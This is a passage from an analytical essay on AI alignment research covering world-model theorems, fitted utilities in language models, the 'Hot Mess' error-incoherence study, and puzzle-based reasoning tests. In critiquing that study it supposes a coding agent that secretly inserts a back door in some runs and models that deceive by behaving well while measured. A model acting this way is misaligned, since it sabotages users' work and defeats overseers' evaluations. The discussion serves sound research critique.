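Wentworth proposed a broader programme of *selection theorems*, which are results about the agents that a process such as evolution or training will favour in a wide range of environments. In *Selection Theorems*, he asks what kind of thing a goal or a world model is and what its inputs are, and finds that existing results answer only small parts of these questions. One result extends the coherence theorems to agents with internal states and replaces the single utility function with several. Wentworth notes that it reveals very little about world models or internal architecture. It also shows only that other strategies are dominated. We might expect selection to remove them, but the result doesn't prove that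 it will.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, shows only that under strong assumptions a good controller acts deterministically. People often cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. But a controller that does the same thing in every state meets the theorem's standard, so the program that always outputs "right" would count as a model of the corridor.

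### The world-model theorem

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a more substantial theorem about an agent in an environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The chance that a given action in one state leads to another state never changes. A *world model*, in their sense, is a set of estimates of these chances.

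The agent acts on a given goal, which is either a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step", or a choice between several sequences. The goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent must satisfy a *regret bound*, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best that any policy could achieve. For example, if δ is 0.2 and the best policy succeeds half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

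The theorem states that the agent's policy then determines every transition probability p to within

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof shows how an outsider can recover these numbers by giving the agent goals and watching its first action. Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch 70% of the time, the hatch closes again afterwards, and we don't know the 70% figure. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a green button and then have the hatch open at most k times in ten pulls, or press a red button and then have the hatch open more than k times in ten pulls. The agent can't change the hatch's odds, so the best it can do is press the button for the more likely outcome.

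| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

We repeat the offer with k rising from 0. A perfect agent switches from red to green when k reaches 7, so we estimate 7/10, or 0.7. An agent with a δ of 0.4 might still press red at 7, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62. It would have to switch at 8, so our estimate would be 0.8.

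A goal with ten pulls has depth 21, with one subgoal for the button and two for each pull. For a perfect agent, the formula then guarantees an error of at most 0.145. With a thousand pulls, the limit falls to about 0.014. Depth can also make up for poor performance. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with a thousand pulls, its behaviour still reveals the hatch's odds to within 0.05.

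The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the hatch opened only 1% of the time, a perfect agent offered ten pulls would bet that it would never open, and we would estimate the chance as zero. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with imperfect performance or limited depth need not have learned about unlikely transitions.

The theorem also does not apply to short-sighted agents, which care only about the state that immediately follows their action. Suppose two levers open the hatch equally often. Choosing either is optimal whether they work 70% or 20% of the time, so we can't infer the odds from the choice. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of any transition probability from an optimal agent of this kind.

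They also tested the recovery procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then queried them with goals of increasing depth. At the greatest depth, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the least experienced agents and 0.031 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's regret bound. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a world model from agents that have one, but provides no evidence about agents built without one.

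### Weaker assumptions

Two papers from 2026 relax the theorem's conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. The lever game shows why the limit is there. An agent that picks its button by tossing a fair coin always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, even though its choices reveal nothing about the hatch.

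*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the bound on every goal with a bound on average regret over a set of test goals. The argument depends on how much a wrong bet lowers the success rate. When k is 7, green succeeds 62% of the time and red 38%, so an agent that always pressed red would lose 38% of the achievable success rate. If it loses only 5%, it presses red at most about 13% of the time. An agent with low average regret must therefore usually bet correctly when the odds are clearly uneven.

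Nayebi also covers agents that can't see the whole state, and for them the conclusion does concern what is inside the agent. Suppose the lever works 70% of the time when oiled and 20% of the time when rusty, but looks the same either way. A sign at the entrance tells the agent which it is. If the agent bets well in both cases, its memory must differ depending on what the sign said. This holds for any mechanism, including a table that uses the sign as part of its index. The result doesn't settle whether the memory holds the sign's text, a probability or a single bit that means "press red".

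Nayebi notes that the memory only has to register differences that the test goals depend on. So a proof based on an AI system's performance on one set of tasks doesn't show what the system represents about other matters.

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), proves that agents that cope with changes to the environment itself must have learned which variables cause which. Suppose a lamp and a light sensor always switch on together. An agent that only pursues goals in this unchanging room needs to know how likely its actions are to switch them both on, but not that the lamp drives the sensor. If somebody may cover the sensor or unscrew the bulb, the agent has to know the direction of the effect to predict what will happen to the other device. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge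 than adapting to new goals.

### What "contain" means

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem in "General agents contain world models" shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses this model to plan or for anything else. They call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, meaning that one can calculate the probabilities from the policy. The paper's title suggests something stronger, a component that the agent consults.

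An agent could play the lever game with ten pulls using only a lookup table of eleven entries, one for each k from 0 to 10. The first seven entries are "red" and the last four are "green". We can recover the 0.7 by counting the reds, but the number appears nowhere in the table, and the agent never calculates it.

The same table can be extended to the experiment's whole environment, which has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a possible next state. That makes 22,000 entries for the bets. After betting, the agent only has to travel to the right state and take the right action each time, and another 400 entries could store which way to go from every state to every other. The full table would easily fit on a phone. It would give the best possible bet for every goal that the recovery procedure uses, and an outsider could extract a world model from it.

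The theorem as stated requires competence at every goal up to depth n, and Cifuentes notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with n. Once n is large, no table could hold answers to all of them, but the list of 2,000 probabilities stays short. A compact agent that handled all those goals would therefore probably work out its answers from something like a stored model. This is a reasonable guess, but it is the agent structure conjecture again. The proof doesn't establish it, because the proof uses only the small set of goals that the table can handle.

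Richens and colleagues also argue that a capable network's activations must encode a world model, since the activations determine the policy. This is true only if we consider the activations for many goals together. To recover the 0.7, we had to question the agent repeatedly and compare its answers. On any single run, the activations might encode nothing about the hatch except which button to press. An interpretability researcher therefore can't conclude from the theorem that a probe will find transition probabilities at some layer.

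The result from Richens and colleagues still proves more than the representation theorems of decision theory, which can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Those beliefs may have nothing to do with the agent's surroundings, whereas the probabilities recovered by Richens and colleagues match the environment to within the error bound. So nobody can train an agent of any internal design to be this competent in an environment whose workings can't be learned.

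### Orbits without forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues show that a model can predict accurately without using the law behind its predictions. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it learned to predict them very accurately. To test whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, they gave it a small amount of information about a new task and looked at how it extrapolated. They call this an *inductive bias probe*. Unlike the probes described earlier, it doesn't read quantities off activations.

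In this case the new task was to predict forces. Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A model that relied on this law should predict forces that follow it, but when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the model's predictions, they found a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) adds that gravitational forces did not emerge in the internal representations either, even with 20 billion tokens of training data, for reasons that remained unclear.

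A simple case shows how a system can predict an orbit without using forces. Suppose a planet moves steadily round a circle with the sun at the centre, covering an angle θ between observations. Its next position is exactly

2 cos θ × (current position) − (previous position).

Suppose a planet circles its star at constant speed, moving through an angle θ between observations. With the star at the origin, the planet's next position is 2 cos θ times its current position, minus its previous position. If θ is 60 degrees, 2 cos θ is 1, so a planet that has moved from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.87) will next be at (−0.5, 0.87). The formula contains no masses or forces, and θ can be calculated from earlier positions, so a system can predict the orbit from past positions alone.

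Yet an outsider could derive Newton's law from these predictions. The change in the planet's velocity between steps points towards the sun, and for short steps its size gives the acceleration. Comparing planets at different distances would show that the acceleration falls with the square of the distance. The predictor "contains" the law in the sense that someone can derive it from the outputs, but the predictor never applies it.

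The orbit experiment is therefore compatible with the world-model theorem. The theorem concerns agents that choose actions in pursuit of many goals, whereas this transformer only predicted paths. Even for an agent, the theorem guarantees only that an outsider can recover what tends to happen next, which the transformer already predicted well. The theorem does not require an agent to have found an explanation like Newton's law, which accounts for why those things happen and applies to tasks other than predicting positions.

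This affects how an extracted world model can be used. Richens and colleagues suggest using one to check whether an agent's plans are safe. That could work even if the agent never consults the model, because the check depends on whether the model matches the world. However, the model may miss rare accidents. Using the model to predict how the agent will handle an unfamiliar task is riskier. Someone who had derived Newton's law from the transformer's predicted orbits would have been wrong to expect the transformer to predict forces that follow that law.

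## Utility functions and inconsistency in language models' choices

Researchers can work out utilities from a language model's choices, just as an outsider can work out a hatch's odds from an agent's bets. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this for 23 models and concluded that large models have value systems and increasingly act on them. In January 2026, another group measured how much models' mistakes vary between attempts and concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The first conclusion is alarming and the second is partly reassuring. Both are claims about what produces a model's behaviour, but the evidence for them is mostly the behaviour itself.

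### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika's group compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. The model was told to reply with only the letter. Because the answers vary, they asked about each pair ten times in each order and recorded how often each outcome won.

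To turn these percentages into utilities, they gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², instead of a single number. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve yields a value below z. If x has mean 1, y has mean 0 and both have variance 0.5, the fraction is 1/√1 = 1. Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the formula predicts that the model will choose x 84% of the time. If the means were 2 apart, it would predict 98%.

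The formula allows for some inconsistency, but not for circular preferences like those in the money pump. If a model made each of the three choices in such a circle 84% of the time, the closest fit would give the outcomes equal means and predict 50% for every pair.

The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 of them to fit the utilities, then predicted which outcome the model would favour in pairs they had held back. They report that the predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 50.3% of the time for a program that picked letters at random. The fit was generally better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss.

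Larger models also came closer to the expected utility rule, under which the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In another test, the researchers described situations that could turn out well or badly, such as Bob working hard for a promotion, with a 70% chance of getting it and a 30% chance of burning out. Larger models' ratings of the starting situations more closely matched their ratings of the likely outcomes. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic odds, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

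This is good evidence that a utility function describes these choices. The finding is much stronger than Shah's construction, which fits any behaviour, because this utility function assigns values to described outcomes and could have failed to predict choices between the held-out pairs. The trend with size is harder to interpret because MMLU questions also have lettered options, so a small model that mixes up which letter belongs to which option will do badly on both tests. Some of the increase in coherence may therefore come from larger models reading the questions more accurately.

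### Question order and wording

Critics soon pointed out that the models often favour one answer letter. When GPT-4o has no clear preference between two outcomes, it tends to answer "A" regardless of their order, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Mazeika's group added an appendix arguing that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to give a letter. If it answers "A" in both orders, it picks each outcome once, so averaging the two orders correctly gives 50%. They found that utilities fitted to averaged answers predicted held-out choices better than those fitted without averaging.

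Averaging recovers indifference in that case, but it can also hide a real effect of position. Suppose a model always chooses x when x comes first and chooses it 40% of the time when it comes second. The average is 70%, the same as for a model that chooses x 70% of the time in either position. The formula assigns both models the same utilities, even though the order of the options can reverse the first model's choice. The better fit from averaging shows that the averaged choices are orderly. But any actual question presents the options in only one order, and the average may predict the answer badly.

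*Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports order effects that are hard to explain as tie-breaking. In comparisons of résumés and colours, several models favoured the first option when all the options were good and later options when the overall quality was lower. A fixed habit of answering "A" when indifferent would not depend on the options' quality. The paper therefore distinguishes superficial tie-breaking from cases where position distorts the model's judgment.

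The forced choice also can't show the preferential gaps that Thornley described. A model with such a gap still has to pick a letter, and its 50% average looks like indifference. Adding a dollar to one option, as in Thornley's example, could distinguish the two, because an indifferent model should then choose that option in both orders, whereas a model with a gap might keep answering "A". Mazeika's group used the firmness of a model's choices as a proxy for completeness, but acknowledged that firm choices could still be arranged at random.

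The prompt's wording raises another difficulty, because it calls the options "observations about the state of the world". A model may therefore treat them as news and judge each by how much it improves on what the model had assumed. Children recover from serious illnesses every day, so hearing that one has recovered changes little, while an unexpected $30 is a pleasant surprise. Someone who prefers the news about the $30 might still choose saving the child over receiving the money. Mazeika and colleagues list a version of this problem among their limitations. A model that already believes cancer has been cured may give a low utility to "cancer has been cured", which makes comparisons between models less reliable. They say this caused little distortion in practice.

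They also checked whether superficial changes to the prompt affect the utilities. For GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, typing errors, different option labels and rephrasings of the question. Inserting long passages about software faults before the question made little difference. These checks are useful, but in all of them the model states a preference between two descriptions, so they don't establish that it would make the same choices if it could bring the outcomes about.

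### How a slight lean becomes an exchange rate

The most widely repeated result from the study concerns the value of lives. Mazeika's group asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. From the curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If asked directly, the same model may deny that it values one country's people above another's.

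A ratio like this can arise from a moderate preference between countries if the model responds only weakly to the number of lives. Suppose, as an invented example, that the curves for two countries both have a slope a of 0.2, and their values of b differ by 0.46. Since 0.2 × ln 10 is also about 0.46, ten lives in the less favoured country have the same utility as one in the other. But if each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model will choose one life in the favoured country over one life in the other only about 68% of the time. The ratio is large because the slope is shallow, which means that the model hardly distinguishes one life from ten.

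A 68% preference for one nationality could still be harmful in a system that screens many applications. Arctotherium later repeated the exercise with a similar method in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*. One commenter in *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a discussion of these results, thought that models probably have reasonably consistent ethical preferences, but that the size and probably even the direction of these preferences change with the framing. The commenter also called "utility maximizer" a large overstatement.

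### Whether the models compute and use utilities

Mazeika's group has some evidence from inside the models. They trained linear probes to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the model's activations while it processed a description of that outcome. In the smallest of three Llama models, with 1 billion parameters, the probes did little better than chance. In the largest, with 70 billion, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

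The larger model's activations therefore contain information about how it will rank an outcome. The model may compute a score for each description and compare the two, which would be a compact way to produce such orderly answers. But a probe would also succeed if the activations only represented how pleasant a description sounds, and the answers depended on something else correlated with pleasantness. Probes for the exit's position in the corridor had the same weakness.

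A further experiment in the study complicates the idea that the utilities belong to the model. The researchers told a model that it was an American politician and asked the same kind of question. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. So the same weights can produce different utility functions, depending on a sentence in the prompt. We would expect this of a network that can rank outcomes by whatever standards the context suggests. The model's answers without such a sentence may reveal a default set of standards, but the good fit of a utility function to those answers doesn't alone show that the default standards play a different role from the simulated Sanders's.

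Mazeika's group tested whether utilities affect other behaviour by asking models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire if they could save only one. In over 60% of cases, the largest models' answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. In an overview figure, the first version of *Utility Engineering* describes this as models "consistently" picking the outcome they rate highest, "revealing active use of their emergent utility functions". The main text of a later version makes the more cautious claim that the models' values are "correlated with their behavior".

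The second description fits the evidence much better. A model might name the most famous painting in the open-ended question and choose the most famous one in the paired questions, without using a utility in either case. The model also only has to produce words in both tests. Its answers don't put any painting at risk, and it doesn't have to give anything up or carry out a plan.

*Do LLMs have desires* describes a more demanding test, which repeats the paired choices with recent models to find out what they prefer, then offers preferred outcomes as incentives for good work. The test needs tasks on which models don't already do their best. Telling a model to give its absolute best effort did not raise its scores on standard science, mathematics and coding tests, but it did improve some kinds of writing, such as persuasive essays and grant abstracts. If promised outcomes improved the essays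 in proportion to their fitted utilities, that would link the utilities to effort, though researchers would still need to rule out that the model was imitating how people respond to incentives.

Mazeika's group also changed the preferences of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by fine-tuning it to answer like a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its open-ended answers matched its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% afterwards. The researchers take the similar rates as a sign that the model still uses its utilities. But the rates would also be similar if the training left most of the relevant utilities and open-ended answers unchanged. A better test would use only questions where the training changed which option had the highest utility, and check whether the open-ended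 answer changed with it.

A fitted utility function can be useful even if we don't know whether the model represents one. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely the possible states of the world are and what it would decide, then estimate how bad it treats each kind of error as being. If a model puts the chance of an illness at 30% and recommends treatment, it is acting as if missing the illness were at least 7/3 times as bad as treating a healthy person. A hospital that disagreed with that weighting could reject the model without knowing whether the weighting is represented inside it.

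### Splitting error into bias and variance

The second study starts from mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether very capable AI will fail by systematically pursuing goals that nobody intended or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. They ran models on the same task many times and divided the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

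Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance.

A multiple-choice question with four options shows how this works. Write an answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure error by squared distance. If A is right, it is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that answers B gives (0, 1, 0, 0), so its error is 1 + 1 = 2, as it is for any wrong answer. Four models then compare as follows:

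| How the model answers | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| All four equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The measure separates the first two models as intended. Both are always wrong, but one repeats the same mistake while the other's answers vary. The last row is more surprising, because that model makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, yet has the highest error-incoherence in the table. Its answers vary because it is usually right. In general, a model that gives one particular wrong answer with probability ε, and is otherwise right, has an error-incoherence of 1 − ε, which approaches 100% as its mistakes become rarer.

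The main results for multiple-choice questions use a different formula, based on the probabilities that models assign to the options, but Hägele's group found qualitatively similar results with the squared-error version. They add up variance and error over all the questions before dividing variance by error, so a model that gets the same tenth of the questions wrong every time scores 0%, while one that gets every question wrong a tenth of the time scores about 90%.

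This calculation also shows that the two groups can interpret the same behaviour in opposite ways. Suppose a model chooses one of two options 84% of the time. If the question asks for a preference, the fitted utilities are one unit apart, as in the earlier example, and the answer counts towards a coherent value system. If the question has a right answer and the model's usual choice is correct, its error-incoherence is 84%. The answers alone don't determine whether the other 16% is noise around a stable utility, as Mazeika's group treats it, or a failure that serves no goal, as Hägele's group does.

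### Results by reasoning length, size and difficulty

Hägele's group tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier reasoning models in 2025, and the openly available Qwen3 family. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a harder science test; SWE-bench, in which a model fixes faults in real software; and questions about AI safety, such as asking a model how it feels about being disconnected. The group usually collected at least 30 attempts per question.

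The clearest result was that when the researchers grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty might explain the increase. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the main experiment, which groups questions this way, leaves the conclusion underdetermined.

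The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the question's median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although accuracy was similar. Still, long reasoning may be a symptom of incoherence rather than a cause, because a model that switches between two answers is likely to write more. The researchers also found that error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when they gave models a larger reasoning budget. If longer reasoning by itself made answers vary more, error-incoherence should have risen.

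In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty, but on hard questions bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

Size had a clearer effect in an artificial task. The researchers trained transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The networks learned to predict each step from the current position, then had to continue from their own predictions. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and bias again fell faster than variance. Hägele's group concludes that these networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it consistently. But the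 networks could also have learned which step to write at each position without representing the lowest point at all, just as a fixed rule can lead to the exit without representing it.

They also asked groups of people to rank AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence or by coherence. The more intelligent one group judged an entity to be, the less coherent another group tended to judge it. The coherence rankings reflect what people take "coherent" to mean, which may have little to do with variance on test questions.

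From this they predict that AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour but will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They don't regard accidents as harmless. They also recommend more research on badly specified training objectives, which they expect to account for more of the remaining error as models improve.

### Whether scattered errors count against a goal

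The inference needs two premises, that consistent errors indicate a goal and that scattered errors indicate the absence of one. The first is false as a general rule. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that a rock is perfectly coherent by this measure, and so is a broken model that gives the same answer to everything. A commenter replied that the study concerns highly capable systems, so the rock example is irrelevant. But capable systems also make consistent errors without pursuing a goal. A model that has learned a popular misconception about chemistry will give the same wrong answer every time because it has a false belief.

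The second premise also has exceptions. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a good opponent is to choose at random, so a player trying to win will vary their moves. A commenter made this point about optimal play in games generally. A planner that picks at random between equally good routes will also reach the same destination in different ways. Its behaviour counts as scattered only if the experimenter records the route rather than the destination.

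A model that rarely pursued a wrong goal would also make errors that look scattered. Suppose a coding agent does its job in 90% of runs and inserts the same back door in the other 10%. This matches the last row of the table, with an error-incoherence of 90%, even though every failure serves the same purpose. RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Variance accounts for practically all of its error, but this is no reason to think that the model lacks goals of its own. He also objects that the study basically assumes away deceptive models, which would behave well while being measured.

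The commenter who defended the study also made a more careful argument for it, that scattered failures would be some evidence against a common worry about AI. The worry is that AI will become good at achieving things in new situations before its goals are reliable there. Such a system should fail consistently, because it can work out the best action for its wrong goal and has no reason to choose at random. The CoinRun agent, for example, consistently ran to the right.

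This linking premise is reasonable where the wrong goal requires a wrong answer, but that isn't the case for most of the questions in the study. Answering a chemistry question correctly would usually serve whatever goal a system had, so its mistakes there reveal gaps in its knowledge. The questions about disconnection are more relevant, and Sonnet 4 responded differently to one of them in nearly every attempt. But these questions are open-ended, with no right answer from which to calculate a bias, so the researchers could measure only how much the responses varied.

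Hägele's group also gives a theoretical reason. They say systems that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, meaning that a system picked at random would almost certainly not be one. RobertM quotes a reply, written by Claude Opus 4.5, that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English. Training doesn't pick systems at random, just as developers don't pick reward functions at random. Counting makes a coherent optimizer seem less likely here, although it made danger seem more likely in the power-seeking theorems.

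The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One of them agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence, and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. Coherence can also mean making few errors, or making related errors within a single attempt. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it to clarify that the measure is separate from the overall amount of error. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", but it still predicts that consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal is less likely.

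### Internal evidence that would decide

The missing experiment on the fitted utilities is an intervention on activations. While a model processes "You receive a kayak", researchers could replace the quantity that the probe reads with its value for "You receive $500,000", without changing the text. If the model then chose the kayak over things it normally prefers, that would show that the quantity influences its answers rather than only correlating with them. Researchers could make the same edit while the model worked as an agent on a task that could lead to either outcome. If it started to work towards the kayak, that would be good evidence that the quantity guides its actions. If only its lettered answers changed, the quantity would be a rating that the model uses to answer questions about preferences.

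Researchers could also repeat the edit with the simulated politicians. If the same quantity controlled the answers under every name, the model would probably have a general mechanism for ranking outcomes by standards set in the prompt. To attribute lasting values to the model itself, researchers would then have to find something that stays the same when the prompt changes.

When failures are scattered, researchers would need to compare the model's internals across runs that went wrong in different ways. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a single score combines failures with different causes and remedies. The same variance could arise if a coding agent had the same target in every run but made different mistakes in pursuing it, if it settled on a new target each time and pursued it competently, or if it had no representation of a target that affected its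 actions.

These three cases lead to different predictions. If the agent has a stable but wrong target and executes its plans badly, better execution will reduce the variance and leave a competent system with the wrong goal. If its target changes between runs, any single run could still do serious damage. Only an agent without a target clearly fits the picture of an industrial accident. Researchers could tell these cases apart by copying the activations that seem to represent the target from one run into another and checking whether the agent's efforts change direction. They have made similar edits in the maze and Sokoban networks, where they already knew the targets.

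## Claims that language models do or do not reason

People argue about whether language models reason on much the same evidence as they argue about models' values, namely what the models write. Someone who says that a model reasoned its way to an answer may mean any of four things:

- Its answers are those that a good reasoner would give.
- A particular procedure, such as adding digit by digit and carrying, produced them.
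- The model's own description of its procedure is accurate.
- The procedure deserves the name "reasoning".

The claim about answers is an as-if claim, and the claim about a procedure is a mechanism claim. People who say that models reason and people who deny it often use evidence for one of the four claims to support another.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely reported denial that language models reason. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

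To free the largest disk, one has to move the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg. One then moves the largest disk and puts the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks,

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1.

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

The solution gets long, but no single move gets harder to find. If we write a move's number in binary, the position of the rightmost 1 gives the disk to move. Move 6 is 110, so the second-smallest disk moves. The smallest disk always goes round the pegs in the same direction, and any other disk has only one legal move when its turn comes.

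Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Near that point the models also wrote less before answering, although most were well below their output limits. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but in River Crossing, another of the puzzles, it went wrong after about four moves of a version that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities and may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

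The evidence for this is the models' accuracy and the chains of thought they wrote. The paper calls these chains internal reasoning, but they are also output, and earlier studies it cites found chains that did not match the final answers. The paper acknowledges that access through a company's interface limited what could be learned about internal states. The collapse supports a conclusion about the reasoning process only if a model with a general procedure would not have failed in this way.

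### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiments had treated a failure to write out every move as a failure to reason. At about ten tokens per move, the full solution for thirteen disks exceeds the limit of 64,000 tokens. In a replication that Lawsen cites, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They did this with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

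He also found a plain mistake in the experiment's use of the River Crossing puzzle. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat for three people, six or more pairs can't cross. The experiment included such cases and counted them as failures.

Shojaee and colleagues then restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs and the Tower of Hanoi to at most 12 disks. But they stood by their conclusion, since the models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. I think this answers the objection about output limits for puzzles of that size, because a model that stops early to save space doesn't make an illegal move first.

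The objection about programs is harder to settle. Shojaee and colleagues reply that solutions to these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a model that writes a solution may only be recalling it. That is fair, but writing a program and carrying out its steps are different tasks, and failing to carry out the steps doesn't show that a model lacks the method. Ku and colleagues borrow cognitive science's distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, which also depends on things like the phrasing of a question.

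A replication by Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave each side some support. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't fully explain the failures. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

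In River Crossing, however, the same model got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The larger puzzle has an easy solution in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over, after 197 trips. Every pair stays together, so there is no need to check who is with whom. A model that noticed this wouldn't need to search. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues nevertheless describe reasoning models as "searchers in a discrete state space", a claim about mechanism that testing the models' answers can't establish.

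### Small errors in long solutions

A solver that knows the right procedure but occasionally makes a mistake will also fail at large puzzles. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the solution with probability p to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
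| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

The drop looks sudden because each extra disk doubles the length of the solution. This is a problem for *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. They assumed that accuracy would fall gradually if the models used real algorithms and abruptly if they matched patterns. Accuracy fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, and they concluded that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb. But they also give the formula behind the table and say that it leads to a sharp collapse. They define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, and any falling curve has such a point.

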